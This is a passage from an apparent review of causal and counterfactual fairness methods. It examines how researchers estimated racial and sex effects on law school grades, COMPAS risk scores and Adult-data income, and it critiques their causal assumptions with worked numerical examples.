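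Kusner and colleagues anticipated the objection that their method was bound to do well on a model that obeys its assumptions, and replied that "this criticism is not warranted". They say machine learning researchers usually test causal methods on simulations in which the assumptions hold, to find out how a method behaves with limited data. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a demonstration of a new definition. But their abstract presents it as a demonstration on a real-world problem, and the check establishes very little about real law students, because it shows only that Full and Unaware would be unfair if the Level 2 model were true.

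The errors in the table show that the Level 2 model is wrong about how much first-year grades vary. It gives them a spread of 1 even among students with the same knowledge, race and sex. If that were true, no predictor could have an error below 1 in the long run, but all four did. This fault is minor, and estimating the spread from the data would correct it. The model also assumes that knowledge is independent of race and sex, and no pattern of errors could show that assumption to be false.

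### Satisfying several causal models at once

Level 2 and Level 3 models give different answers about what would have happened to the same student. In the invented example, the Level 3 equations add 8 points to the test score of a group 1 student who changes group, so a score of 34 becomes 42. A Level 2 model fitted to the same averages would multiply the score by 38/30, which gives about 43. The gap between the models is wider for students with high scores. A predictor that is exactly fair under one model can therefore be unfair under the other.

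Russell, Kusner and colleagues responded to this problem in *When Worlds Collide* (2017) by training a single predictor to be approximately fair under several causal models. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as comparing the prediction for each student with the prediction for that student's counterfactual version. If the two differ by more than a chosen tolerance, the method adds a penalty to the predictor's error.

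A predictor that ignores group membership might add half the college average to one twentieth of the test score. For the student with a college average of 3.2 and a test score of 34, the additive model's counterfactual of 3.6 and 42 raises the prediction by 0.6. With a tolerance of 0.1, the penalty is 0.5. The multiplicative model's counterfactual adds a penalty of about 0.55. Training then adjusts the predictor to keep the grade errors and all these penalties small, and the researcher decides how much weight the penalties get.

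The approach suits cases where experts disagree and can each write down a model. It does not protect against an error that all the models share, and every model described so far assumes that the unobserved part of a student's record is independent of race. De Lara and colleagues add that Russell and colleagues did not prove that the trained predictor approaches the best possible one as the data grows.

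### Hidden causes of grades and test scores

Researchers cannot list every possible hidden cause, but they can estimate how much one of a given strength would distort their results. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) did this for the Law School data in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, with race as the sensitive attribute. In their causal graph, race influences college grades and LSAT scores, and college grades also influence LSAT scores. They then considered a hidden factor affecting both grades and LSAT scores, which would make the residuals of the two correlated.

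Their procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the equations on the assumption that the residuals are uncorrelated, and train a predictor on the residuals, as Fair Add does.
2. Choose a correlation between −1 and 1, refit the equations with the residuals correlated to that degree, and treat this second model as the truth.
3. Use the second model to work out what each student's grades and score would have been with a different race.
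4. Give these counterfactual records to the original predictor and see how much its predictions change. The average squared change is the predictor's unfairness.

If the chosen correlation is zero, the two models agree and the unfairness is zero. Unfairness jumps as the correlation rises to about 0.1, rises only slightly between 0.1 and 0.9, and climbs more steeply again above 0.9. Negative correlations produce less unfairness than positive ones. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the initial jump comes from a slight misfit of the model and the final climb from numerical instability. If they are right, only the nearly flat stretch in the middle reflects hidden confounding, and the predictor is robust to a good deal of it.

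With linear equations, a hidden cause of both college grades and test scores would not create any unfairness. Suppose that changing group raises college grades by 0.4 and test scores by 8. Of those 8 points, 6 are a direct effect and 2 come through college grades, because each grade point adds 5 points to the test score. Now suppose that expensive tutoring raises both grades and test scores, and an analyst who doesn't know about it concludes that each grade point adds 10. The analyst will wrongly attribute 4 points to the route through grades and 4 to the direct effect, but the total will still be 8, because the groups' averages determine it. When a student's group changes, the predicted score and the actual score both rise by 8, so the residual stays the same. The unfairness that Kilbertus and colleagues measured must therefore come from curved relationships (they fitted polynomials) or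 from the fitting procedure itself.

They also report that the Full and Unaware predictors were more unfair than the residual predictor at every correlation. This comparison is weaker than it looks because they measured unfairness differently for the two kinds of predictor. They measured the residual predictor's unfairness by how much its predictions changed when race changed, but measured the others' by how far their predictions were from the residual predictor's for the same actual students. By the second measure, a predictor that gave everyone the same grade would count as unfair, even though changing a student's race would not change its prediction.

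The test leaves out the bigger danger, a hidden factor that affects students' records and is also associated with race. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, warns that a classifier designed to be causally fair will be unfair in use if the real world does not satisfy the causal assumptions.

### College grades above 4.0

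Adding the same amount to every student's college average can push some averages above 4.0, the highest possible. This happened to some of the counterfactual students when De Lara and colleagues fitted the additive model from Russell and colleagues to black and white students in the Law School data. In the invented example, a member of group 1 with an average of 3.8 would have had 4.2 in group 0.

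Their alternative uses *optimal transport* instead of causal equations. Optimal transport is a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. To find out what black students' records would have been had they been white, it pairs them with counterparts who, taken together, have the same distribution of grades and scores as the actual white students. It chooses the pairing that makes the total squared distance between students and counterparts as small as possible. With a single variable, this preserves rank, so a student at the 70th percentile of one group corresponds to the 70th percentile of the other. No counterpart has an average above 4.0, because no actual student does.

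De Lara and colleagues estimated the pairing from 800 students in each group. It was poor for students with unusual records, who had few similar students in the sample, but overall the pairs resembled those from the additive model. This is because optimal transport provably finds the same counterfactuals as the causal model if the true equations are linear and additive and race has no confounders.

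They also trained predictors on 13,109 students, with a penalty for treating students differently from their counterparts. Increasing the penalty reduced both unfairness and accuracy. Unfairness fell at nearly the same rate whether measured with the additive causal model or with transport, so a school that accepted the additive model could have used either.

Transport avoids impossible grades but still depends on the main causal assumption, that the groups differ only in race and its effects. Placing a black student's counterfactual record in the distribution of white students makes sense only if that is true. The user also has to choose a pairing. De Lara and colleagues prove that for any classifier that satisfies demographic parity, some pairing exists under which the classifier counts as counterfactually fair, so a dishonest user could exploit the choice. They conclude that anyone who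 uses such a pairing should have to justify it.

### How students respond to a prediction

All these predictors aim to treat a student the same in both worlds at the moment of prediction. In *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness*, Zuo, Xie and colleagues (2024) point out that people react to predictions, for instance by working to improve a low score, and that equal treatment can still lead to unequal results later. They propose that a person's future outcome, after any reaction to the prediction, should be the same as it would have been with a different sensitive attribute.

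In a simplified law school model, sex and a single unobserved quantity, possibly knowledge, determine college grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades. Suppose a student is heading for a first-year grade of 0.2 but would be heading for 0.6 if their sex were different. A counterfactually fair predictor gives the student the same prediction, and the same incentive to improve, in both worlds. If the student responds by gaining 0.3 in each, the grades become 0.5 and 0.9, still 0.4 apart. Zuo and colleagues prove that the gap persists whenever the outcome depends on the sensitive attribute and people's reactions depend only on the prediction and their background factors.

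To close the gap, a predictor has to give the student a stronger incentive in the world where the grade is lower. Zuo and colleagues do this for linear models by including the square of the student's *counterfactual* outcome in the prediction. With the right weight on that square, the student gains the counterfactual outcome plus an amount that is the same in both worlds. Before adding that shared amount, the student's final outcome is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 in the actual world and 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 in the other.

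On 1,000 simulated people, the average difference between the two future outcomes was 1.296 with both an ordinary predictor and a counterfactually fair one, and zero with the new predictor. The new predictor was also more accurate than the counterfactually fair one, with a mean squared error of 0.064 compared with 0.520, because the counterfactual outcome contains useful information. But the simulated people followed the assumed equations and reacted exactly as the theory required. A law school would have to know how strongly its students respond to a prediction, and whether they respond by learning more law or only by raising their scores.

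### A 2026 method based on ranks

Fair K discards everything about a student except estimated knowledge. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) try to use more of each student's record. They start with an ordinary predictor that may use race and adjust its output without retraining it. They assume that an estimate of each student's underlying ability is available and that ability is independent of the sensitive attribute.

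The adjustment compares students with others in their own group who have about the same ability. Suppose a black student's predicted grade is higher than those of 70% of black students with similar ability. The method takes the 70th percentile prediction for black students and for white students of that ability, and averages the two, weighted by group size. If the prediction is 0.1 for black students and 0.3 for white students, and black students make up a tenth of the total, the adjusted prediction is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.28. A white student with the same ability and rank also gets 0.28.

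This relies on a slightly different counterfactual. In the residual model, students keep all their background factors when their race changes. Here they keep only their ability, and everything else that affected their record, such as a noisy neighbour during homework, is redrawn at random. A predictor is then counterfactually fair if its predictions have the same distribution for black and white students of equal ability.

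Generali Lince and colleagues tested the method on black and white students in the Law School data. They estimated ability with the Level 2 knowledge model and, separately, with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns hidden factors from data. Unfairness is a squared distance between the two groups' predictions at equal ability, and the overall gap is a squared distance between those predictions when ability is ignored. Each figure in the table is a ratio to the unadjusted predictor, so an unfairness of 0.1 means a tenth of the original unfairness remains.

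| Ability estimated with | Predictor | Error | Unfairness | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge model | Fair K | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Knowledge model | Demographic parity method | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.0046 |
| Knowledge model | New method | 1.054 | 0.0091 | 0.0015 |
| Autoencoder | Fair K | 1.003 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder | Demographic parity method | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.0068 |
| Autoencoder | New method | 1.002 | 0.2 | 0.77 |

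With the knowledge model, the new method removed over 99% of the unfairness and increased the error by 5%, while Fair K increased it by 9%. Generali Lince and colleagues say the method designed only for demographic parity failed to reduce unfairness, which seems harsh because it removed 91% by their own measure.

The results for the same students are very different with the autoencoder. The new method now leaves 77% of the overall gap between black and white students in place, and counts most of that gap as fair. The demographic parity method, which removes nearly all of the gap, makes counterfactual unfairness more than 16 times worse. This happens because the autoencoder's estimate of ability still differs considerably between black and white students. Fair K uses only that estimate, so its predictions would have much the same distribution in both groups if the estimate were independent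 of race, but 69% of the original gap remains.

Generali Lince and colleagues acknowledge among their method's limitations that bias may persist if estimated ability remains associated with the sensitive attribute. In their results, two ways of estimating ability from the same columns lead to opposite conclusions about whether a predictor that closes the racial gap is fair.

### Is knowledge independent of race and sex?

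The assumption that knowledge is independent of race is hard to believe if taken literally. If race affects which schools children attend and how teachers treat them, it will affect what they know by the time they reach law school. Knowledge would then be a mediator, and a predictor based on it would not be counterfactually fair.

The best defence of the assumption is that K represents something closer to what students would have known if everyone had been treated as members of the same group than to what they actually know, because K is a background factor that race and sex cannot influence. On this reading, the assumption allows that black and white students may arrive with different amounts of knowledge, but treats any such difference as an effect of race, which counterfactual fairness forbids holding against a student. Independence then follows if, as Kusner and colleagues expect, race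 and sex have no confounders. Many people would also find this the right moral starting point, because the alternative is to suppose that one group would have had less ability even under equal treatment.

The data can neither support nor undermine this defence. Suppose that actual knowledge is lower by an amount g in group 1, so that K = K₀ − gR, where K₀ is independent of race. Putting this into the equation for average college grades gives

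a₁ + b₁K₀ + (c₁ − b₁g)R + d₁S

which has the same form as before, with a different weight on race. The other two equations absorb the change in the same way. A gap of 0.4 in college grades could therefore consist entirely of biased grading, or of 0.1 from biased grading and 0.3 from a real difference in knowledge, and the model would fit every student's record equally well in either case.

These two accounts have different implications for a law school. If grading is biased, correcting for it gives a more accurate picture of what students know. If schooling has left some students knowing less, the correction credits them with knowledge they would have had under better conditions. Both corrections may be just, but they need different arguments. Kusner and colleagues allow a version of their definition in which some causal routes are acceptable, and a school that considered actual preparation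 a legitimate factor could use it. The school would then have to decide how much of the gap came from preparation, which can't be determined from the three academic measures in the table.

Parents' wealth and the region where a student grew up are associated with race and affect grades, but it is debatable whether a student's own race causes them. If it does not, they are confounders. Students' unobserved advantages then differ by race for reasons that are not effects of race, so neither K nor the residuals are independent of race. Law schools also chose these students partly by their scores, which can make ability and race associated among enrolled students even if they were independent among applicants.

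Even someone who accepts independence has reason to doubt the size of the correction for an individual student. In the residual model, race changes every student's college average by the same amount, whether the student grew up in a wealthy suburb or attended a failing school. The correction is a group average, and some students will have lost much more than that because of their race, and others almost nothing.

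## Splitting the racial gap in COMPAS scores into causal parts

Black defendants in Broward County got higher COMPAS scores than white defendants, and police also rearrested more of them within two years. Several researchers have used causal graphs to estimate how much race itself, criminal records, and differences in age and sex each contribute to these gaps. They all used ProPublica's records but reached very different conclusions. One paper calls the scores severely discriminatory, another concludes that they violate antidiscrimination doctrine, and a third finds that race has no effect on them.

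### A direct effect on rearrest

Nabi and Shpitser compared black and white defendants. In their graph, race influences rearrest both directly and through prior convictions, and age and sex are background variables. They assumed, for illustration, that it is fair to use prior convictions, so only the direct effect counted as discrimination.

The estimated direct effect of race is an odds ratio of 1.3. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In ProPublica's tables, 39% of white defendants had a new arrest, so their odds were 39 to 61, or 0.64. Multiplying by 1.3 gives odds of 0.83, which means that about 45% of these defendants would have had a new arrest if they had been black but had kept the same prior convictions.

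Nabi and Shpitser then trained a predictor of rearrest in which race had almost no direct effect. They used Bayesian additive regression trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and draws candidate models at random, favouring those that fit the data. They rejected every candidate whose odds ratio for the direct effect fell outside 0.95 to 1.05. The constrained predictor correctly predicted 66.4% of test cases, compared with 67.8% for an unconstrained one. Removing race from the data instead lowered accuracy to 64.0%.

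They had expected removing race to reduce accuracy more than constraining the direct effect would, since race is informative. But the size of the difference is puzzling because, as they point out, forcing the direct effect to zero in a simple linear model is the same as leaving race out. Regression trees are more flexible, and the constraint still allowed a small direct effect, but chance may also have played a part. The paper gives no margin of error for the accuracies or for the 1.3.

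### How a score can show a direct effect without using race

Nabi and Shpitser also tested whether the COMPAS score itself was biased. They had neither the vendor's formula nor all of its inputs, so they trained a model to use prior convictions, age and sex to predict whether a defendant's score was high. They left out race because the vendor's formula doesn't use it. They then estimated the direct effect of race as an odds ratio of 2.1 and concluded from this that the vendor's model is "severely discriminatory".

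Nabi and Shpitser's approximation uses only prior convictions, age and sex, so it gives the same result for a black and a white defendant who match on all three. Race therefore has no direct effect in it, which means an odds ratio of 1. Nabi and Shpitser got 2.1 because they measured the effect in a larger model that includes race and only had to agree with the approximation on average. For example, if the approximation gives a 40% chance of a high score to people with a certain record, age and sex, and half of those people are black, the larger model can give black defendants 50% and white defendants 30%.

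The odds ratio of 2.1 therefore seems to measure how much scores differed between black and white defendants with the same prior convictions, age and sex. Nabi and Shpitser describe it as a ratio of the odds of recidivism, but the outcome they modelled was the score. The ratio is also consistent with ProPublica's regression. If a white defendant has a one in three chance of a high score, an odds ratio of 2.1 gives a comparable black defendant a 51% chance, which is about 50% more likely. ProPublica, which held more variables fixed, estimated 45% more likely.

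If the software doesn't take race as an input, such a difference must come from inputs the analyst lacks or has measured badly. Employment, which is missing from the data, could be one of them. Suppose that being out of work adds 1 point to a score, and that at every number of prior offences half of group 1 and a fifth of group 0 are out of work. Group 1 will then score 0.3 points higher on average than people in group 0 with the same record, and only an analyst with employment data can tell that this is an indirect effect through employment.

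Crude measurement has the same result. Suppose the score adds 0.1 for each prior offence, but the analyst knows only whether a defendant has more than two. If members of group 1 in the higher category average eight prior offences and members of group 0 average five, their average scores will differ by 0.3. This difference comes entirely from prior offences, but it will look like a direct effect.

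A direct effect of race on COMPAS scores is the part of the racial gap that remains after accounting for the recorded mediators. It matters because defendants with the same recorded history got different scores, but it doesn't show that anybody used race to compute them.

### The standard fairness model applied to COMPAS

In their 2023 paper, Plečko and Bareinboim compared white defendants with all others. Their graph follows the standard fairness model, with juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge as mediators and age and sex as confounders. In their earlier paper, they tested these data and found that race was associated with both age and sex, though they don't claim to know why.

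Let A be 1 for non-white defendants and 0 for white defendants, let z stand for age and sex and w for the three mediators, and let Ŷ = 1 be a prediction of reoffending. If the graph is right, each part of the gap can be computed from the table:

direct = Σ [P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, z, w) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, z, w)] × P(w | A = 0, z) × P(z | A = 0)

indirect = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, z, w) × [P(w | A = 1, z) − P(w | A = 0, z)] × P(z | A = 0)

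spurious = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, z) × [P(z | A = 1) − P(z | A = 0)]

The direct part is the gap between defendants of different races who have the same age, sex and criminal record. Of the other two parts, one comes from racial differences in criminal records and the other from racial differences in the mix of ages and sexes.

Plečko and Bareinboim applied this split to the vendor's predictions, to actual rearrest, and to a fairer predictor they built. The table gives the results in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

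| Outcome | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's predictions | 6 ± 2.96 | 7.73 ± 1.53 | 3.75 ± 1.58 | 17.5 |
| Rearrest | −0.08 ± 2.59 | 5.06 ± 1.24 | 3.17 ± 1.53 | 8.2 |
| Fairer predictor | −0.72 ± 1.11 | 0.25 ± 1.98 | 2.75 ± 1.22 | 2.3 |

The paper prints the indirect and spurious effects with the opposite signs because it measures them from non-white to white and then subtracts them. For the vendor's predictions, the total gap is 6 − (−7.73) − (−3.75) = 17.48. For rearrest, it is −0.08 − (−5.06) − (−3.17) = 8.15. Adding the printed figures for the vendor would instead give −5.48, which could wrongly suggest that the scores favoured non-white defendants.

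The estimated direct effect of race on rearrest is close to zero, meaning that white and non-white defendants with the same record, age and sex were rearrested at about the same rate. The direct effect on the vendor's predictions, however, is 6 points, with higher predictions for the non-white defendants. The unrecorded inputs that produced this difference might have been justified if they had identified people who were more likely to be rearrested, but then rearrest should show a direct effect too.

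That argument holds only if no hidden factor influences both the mediators and the outcome. Take the earlier equation W = 2A + u, where W is a person's criminal-history index, and let u be the person's tendency to break the law. Suppose that police watch group 1 more closely both before and after release, so that an index of later arrests also equals 2A + u. The true direct effect is then 2. But an analyst who compares people with the same W finds no difference between the groups, because the later-arrest index equals W for everyone. At the same W, members of group 1 have a lower tendency to break the law, which offsets the extra arrests caused by closer policing. The analyst therefore reports a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 2, which add up to the correct total but split it wrongly.

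A tendency to break the law is an obvious candidate for such a hidden factor, and the COMPAS data doesn't record it. The near-zero direct effect of race on rearrest is therefore weak evidence that police treated similar people alike after release.

### The business necessity test

In employment law, an employer can defend a practice that disadvantages one group by showing that the business needs it. Plečko and Bareinboim turn this defence into a test for predictors. Someone must first decide which of the three routes (direct, indirect and spurious) are necessary. The effect of race on the prediction must be zero along any route that isn't necessary. It must equal the effect of race on the actual outcome along any route that is, so that the predictor cannot exaggerate a difference merely because the route is allowed.

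The test leads to demographic parity if no route is allowed, and to *predictive parity* if every route is allowed. Predictive parity requires that people with the same score have the same chance of rearrest whatever their race. Both criteria can hold at once only if rearrest is unrelated to race, but a court could choose a standard between them by allowing some routes and not others.

For COMPAS, Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a hearing in which a Broward County court allows racial differences that arise through the spurious route (age and sex), but not through the direct or indirect routes. The vendor's predictions fail on the direct and indirect routes, because those effects, 6 and 7.73 points, are clearly different from zero. They pass on the spurious route, because the effect of 3.75 points is statistically indistinguishable from the 3.17 points for rearrest. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude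 that the predictions violate the legal doctrines of disparate treatment and disparate impact.

No court held such a hearing, and the researchers call their choice of routes "arbitrary". But the test's result doesn't depend on the hypothetical ruling. If the court allowed all three routes, the vendor's direct effect would have to match the −0.08 for rearrest, and its indirect effect would have to match the 5.06. If the estimates are independent, the differences are about 3 and 2.7 standard errors, so the predictions would fail again.

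The legal conclusion is much less secure, because a direct effect that runs through unrecorded questionnaire answers fits disparate treatment poorly, and business necessity is a defence in employment law. The estimates do support the narrower claim that the vendor's predictions differed more by race than rearrest did.

Plečko and Bareinboim appear to have treated the vendor's ten-point score as a yes-or-no prediction, in which case some of the excess of 17.5 over 8.2 may come from the cut-off rather than from discrimination. Suppose everyone in one group has a 55% risk of rearrest and everyone in another group has a 45% risk. The rearrest rates differ by 10 points, but if a court labels everyone above 50% as high risk, the rates of high-risk labels differ by 100 points, even though the risk estimates are perfect. Plečko and Bareinboim's proof that an accurate probability satisfies predictive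 parity doesn't carry over to a high-or-low label based on that probability.

### The price of removing an effect

The fairer predictor in the table comes from the program fairadapt, which uses optimal transport to remove the direct and indirect effects from the data before training. Most of the remaining 2.3-point gap is the spurious part, which the imaginary court allowed. Plečko and Bareinboim also built predictors for other rulings. The gap between white and non-white defendants was smallest when they allowed no route, but the scores meant different things for the two groups. Allowing both the indirect and the spurious route had the opposite result.

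Methods designed only to equalize rates of positive predictions do not reliably remove the direct, indirect and spurious effects behind the gap. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) tried three such methods on COMPAS. One gives some training records more weight, another adds a constraint during training, and the third changes borderline predictions afterwards. All three shrank the overall gap considerably, but the separate effects could remain. For example, the overall gap can be zero because a direct effect of 5 points in one direction cancels an indirect effect of 5 points in the other.

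In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) estimated how much accuracy a predictor of rearrest loses when each effect is removed. They measured accuracy as the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen recidivist above a randomly chosen non-recidivist, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect ranking. Because the loss from removing an effect depends on which others have already been removed, they averaged the loss over every possible order of removal.

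Removing the indirect effect lowered predictive performance by about 12 percentage points and narrowed the racial gap in predictions by 5. Removing the spurious effect lowered performance by 6 points and narrowed the gap by 3, a slightly larger reduction in the gap for each point of performance lost. Removing the direct effect lowered performance by almost nothing, as expected if that effect was already close to zero.

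These losses of accuracy could matter in court. Plečko and Bareinboim cite European Court of Justice rulings that accepted such a loss as a justification for using a variable associated with a protected group. A vendor could use the 12 points to argue that courts need criminal records to predict rearrest.

But the 12 points of accuracy are lost to a particularly strict requirement. In the invented model where the score is A + 0.5W and W = 2A + u, a linear predictor without a direct effect cannot use A, and one without an indirect effect cannot use W, so a linear predictor with neither effect must give everyone the same score. The predictor 0.5u is counterfactually fair and still gives individuals different scores. It equals 0.5W − A, so its indirect effect of 1 and direct effect of −1 cancel. Under Plečko and Bareinboim's analysis, it would be unfair along both routes. The neural networks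 they used for COMPAS are more flexible than a linear formula, but a court that cared only about the total effect of race could probably keep more of the accuracy.

### A graph in which race has no effect

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim tried to learn the causal graph from the data instead of assuming it. They compared black defendants with everyone else and split each of the other variables into two categories: up to two prior offences or more than two, a misdemeanour or a felony charge, and a score of up to 5 or above 5.

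They used the Fast Causal Inference algorithm, which starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes the link if the two are independent once it holds some of the others fixed. It then infers what it can about the direction of the remaining links. For example, two variables may be unrelated to each other but both related to a third, and become related when the algorithm holds the third fixed. The third variable then cannot be a cause of either, because if it were, the two would have been related from the start. Many links remain ambiguous because different graphs can imply the same pattern of correlations.

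Rho and colleagues used background assumptions to settle the ambiguous links. They assumed that race, sex and age do not cause one another, and that nothing in a criminal record causes any of the three. Prior offences come before the current charge, so the charge cannot cause them. The researchers allowed for a hidden common cause wherever one was possible.

In the resulting graph, no chain of arrows leads from race to the score. The background assumptions the researchers list allow arrows from race to prior offences and from race to the score, so these arrows must be missing either because the algorithm ruled them out or because the researchers preferred hidden common causes where both were possible. If the algorithm finds that race does not cause prior offences, and the researchers have already assumed that prior offences do not cause race, only a hidden common cause can explain why the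 two are correlated.

The direct and indirect effects of race are therefore zero by assumption. Yet the graph that the paper uses to introduce its terms has an arrow from race to prior criminal record, because judges may treat the same act more severely if the defendant is of a particular race. The graph fitted to the data omits this arrow, and the paper doesn't explain why that reason no longer applies.

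#### Ranges instead of single estimates

Rho and colleagues' method randomly samples thousands of the structural causal models that fit the data and reports the range covering the middle 95% of the effect sizes they give. A hidden factor could take any number of values, but Rho and colleagues prove that considering a limited number is enough. With four yes-or-no variables, as in their graph for race, a hidden factor with 2⁴ + 1 = 17 values can reproduce any pattern in the data together with any possible effect size. In a simulation where the true effects were known, the ranges contained them.

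About 49% of black defendants and 23.5% of others had scores above 5, a raw gap of 25.4 percentage points. For race, the spurious effect was between 23.5 and 27.7 points. Sampling thousands of models contributed almost nothing to this result, because if race has no effect on the score, the whole gap is spurious by definition and anyone can read it from the table. The range is about as wide as the sampling error for several thousand defendants.

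The results for age and sex better show how the method handles uncertainty in the graph. The direct effect of being over 30 on the chance of a high score was between −23.5 and 0.1 points, and the range for the spurious effect of age was 42 points wide. The indirect effect of being male was between −5.8 and 17.4 points.

#### What the spurious effect means

Rho and colleagues conclude that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race, which follows immediately from their graph. But they also say that if a non-black defendant had been black, the chance of a high score would have been 23 to 27 percentage points higher through spurious paths. This contradicts their conclusion, because changing a person's race in their graph does not change the score. The 23 to 27 points are a difference between two groups of people.

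They nevertheless argue that courts should regard the spurious route as unfair. They give a defendant's zip code as an example of a hidden common cause, and say that software able to infer it may discriminate against black people even if race itself has no effect. The worry is reasonable, but zip code is a poor example of a common cause because where people live does not determine their race. Race may well affect where people live, which would make zip code a mediator and its contribution to the gap an indirect effect.

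### Why the results differ

| Analysis | Groups | Outcome | Mediators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nabi and Shpitser | Black, white | Rearrest | Prior convictions | Direct odds ratio 1.3 |
| Nabi and Shpitser | Black, white | High score | Prior convictions | Direct odds ratio 2.1 |
| Plečko and Bareinboim | Non-white, white | Rearrest | Juvenile and prior offences, charge | Direct −0.1, indirect 5.1, spurious 3.2 points |
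| Plečko and Bareinboim | Non-white, white | Vendor's prediction | Juvenile and prior offences, charge | Direct 6, indirect 7.7, spurious 3.8 points |
| Rho and colleagues | Black, all others | Score above 5 | None for race | Direct 0, indirect 0, spurious 23 to 28 points |

Some of the disagreement is about which gap to explain. ProPublica's error rates imply that about 59% of black defendants and 34% of white defendants had medium or high scores, a gap of 25 points. Plečko and Bareinboim divide up a gap of only 17.5 points, probably because they count Hispanic defendants and several smaller groups as non-white, and these groups had lower scores than black defendants. Rho and colleagues instead group these defendants with white defendants, and acknowledge that comparing Hispanic defendants with everyone else would have given entirely different results.

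The estimated direct effect also depends on which mediators are included. Nabi and Shpitser's odds ratio of 1.3 for rearrest amounts to about 6 points, well outside the margin of error around Plečko and Bareinboim's −0.08. The two analyses define the groups differently, and Nabi and Shpitser also left out juvenile offences and the degree of the charge. If those differ by race and help predict rearrest, the estimated direct effect includes their contribution.

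The estimated effect of race depends most on which arrows the causal graph includes. Under Plečko and Bareinboim's graph, white defendants would have been 13.7 percentage points more likely to get a high-risk prediction if they had not been white, counting direct and indirect effects together. Under the graph that Rho and colleagues use, the corresponding effect is zero. The results differ mainly because Plečko and Bareinboim's graph has an arrow from race to criminal records, while Rho and colleagues' graph has a hidden common cause of the two instead.

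Neither graph is very believable. Rho and colleagues' graph implies that race had no influence on anyone's criminal record in Broward County, which is hard to accept. Plečko and Bareinboim assume that nothing unrecorded affects both a person's record and the score, but the vendor's questionnaire covers many things that could. A more realistic graph would include both the arrow from race to criminal record and the hidden factors. The data would then probably give wide ranges for each effect, as they did for age.

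In such cases, according to Nabi and Shpitser, researchers can look for data on the hidden factor, settle for a range of possible values, or estimate a broader effect that includes some additional routes. They should not remove arrows from the causal graph just to make the calculation work. For recidivism, Nabi and Shpitser would rather admit failure and wait for a better method than apply a faulty correction that leaves discrimination in place.

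### Who decides whether prior convictions count

Even a perfect decomposition would not determine how much of the gap is objectionable. In Plečko and Bareinboim's figures for the vendor, the objectionable part is 6 points for someone who accepts the use of criminal records, 13.7 for someone who doesn't, and all 17.5 for someone who also rejects the use of age and sex.

Nabi and Shpitser say that which routes are unfair depends on the field. A fitness test, for example, may be a fair reason to reject an applicant for construction work, but not for accounting. Plečko and Bareinboim expect social consensus and legal requirements to settle the matter. Both pairs of researchers still make a provisional choice for COMPAS. Nabi and Shpitser allow prior convictions, while the imaginary court in Plečko and Bareinboim's example forbids them.

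A real court might want finer distinctions. Plečko and Bareinboim give another invented case, in which a judge allows the use of age, prior offences and the degree of the charge but forbids the use of juvenile offences and sex. The basic version of the standard fairness model cannot handle this ruling, because it combines all the mediators into one indirect effect and all the confounders into one spurious effect. The analyst would have to specify how juvenile offences, prior offences and charges influence one another, which the model was meant to make unnecessary.

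There is a good case for allowing prior convictions, because they help predict rearrest and usually reflect something the defendant did. The case against allowing them is that a record also depends on where police patrol, whom they stop and what prosecutors charge, so two people who behaved the same way can have different records. Plečko and Bareinboim cite bias in policing and criminal justice as a reason to draw the arrow from race to the record.

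Both arguments can be partly right, since some of the 7.73 points may come from differences in conduct and the rest from differences in policing. To separate the two, an analyst would need data on offences that never led to an arrest, but the file contains only arrests and charges.

The business necessity test doesn't solve this problem either. If a court allows the indirect route, the vendor's indirect effect has to match the 5.06 points for rearrest. But rearrest also depends on whom the police choose to arrest. To the extent that biased policing produced those 5.06 points, a score would have to reproduce the bias to pass.

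## Estimating the effect of sex and race on income in the Adult data

In the Adult data, about 31% of men and 11% of women have an income above $50,000. Causal studies try to divide this roughly 20-point gap among marital status, education, work and sex itself. Several attribute most of it to marital status, but that result probably reflects how the data was assembled more than how employers treated women.

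### The usual graph and its unfair routes

Many researchers use a graph close to that of Nabi and Shpitser's *Fair Inference On Outcomes*. In this graph, sex influences marital status, education, work (occupation, type of employer and weekly hours) and income. Marital status influences education, work and income, education influences work and income, and work influences income. Age and nationality are background variables. *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder* (2020) uses a simpler scheme, in which sex influences every other variable except race, age and native country.

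Nabi and Shpitser count as unfair the direct route from sex to income and every route that goes first from sex to marital status. They don't defend this choice for Adult, but a hiring example elsewhere in the paper suggests a reason, which is that employers should not penalise women for having children. Adult has no column for children, so marital status would be a rough substitute. They imagine a bank predicting people's incomes to find reliable borrowers. A bank would have another reason to exclude marital status, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by it.

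Treating both routes as unfair also makes the unfair effect possible to estimate. The graph allows for a hidden factor, such as poor health, that affects both whether people marry and what they earn. If such a factor exists, an analyst cannot separate the direct effect from the effect through marital status, but can still compute the two combined.

Other researchers classify the routes differently. Zhang, Wu and Wu object to any route that passes through marital status. In *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (2023), Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues accept any route that includes education, even if it also includes marital status.

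| Route from sex to income | Nabi and Shpitser | Zhang, Wu and Wu | Binkytė and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Through marital status only | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Through marital status, then education | Unfair | Unfair | Acceptable |
| Through education, then marital status | Not in their graph | Unfair | Acceptable |
| Through education only | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
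| Through occupation only | Acceptable | Acceptable | Occupation left out |

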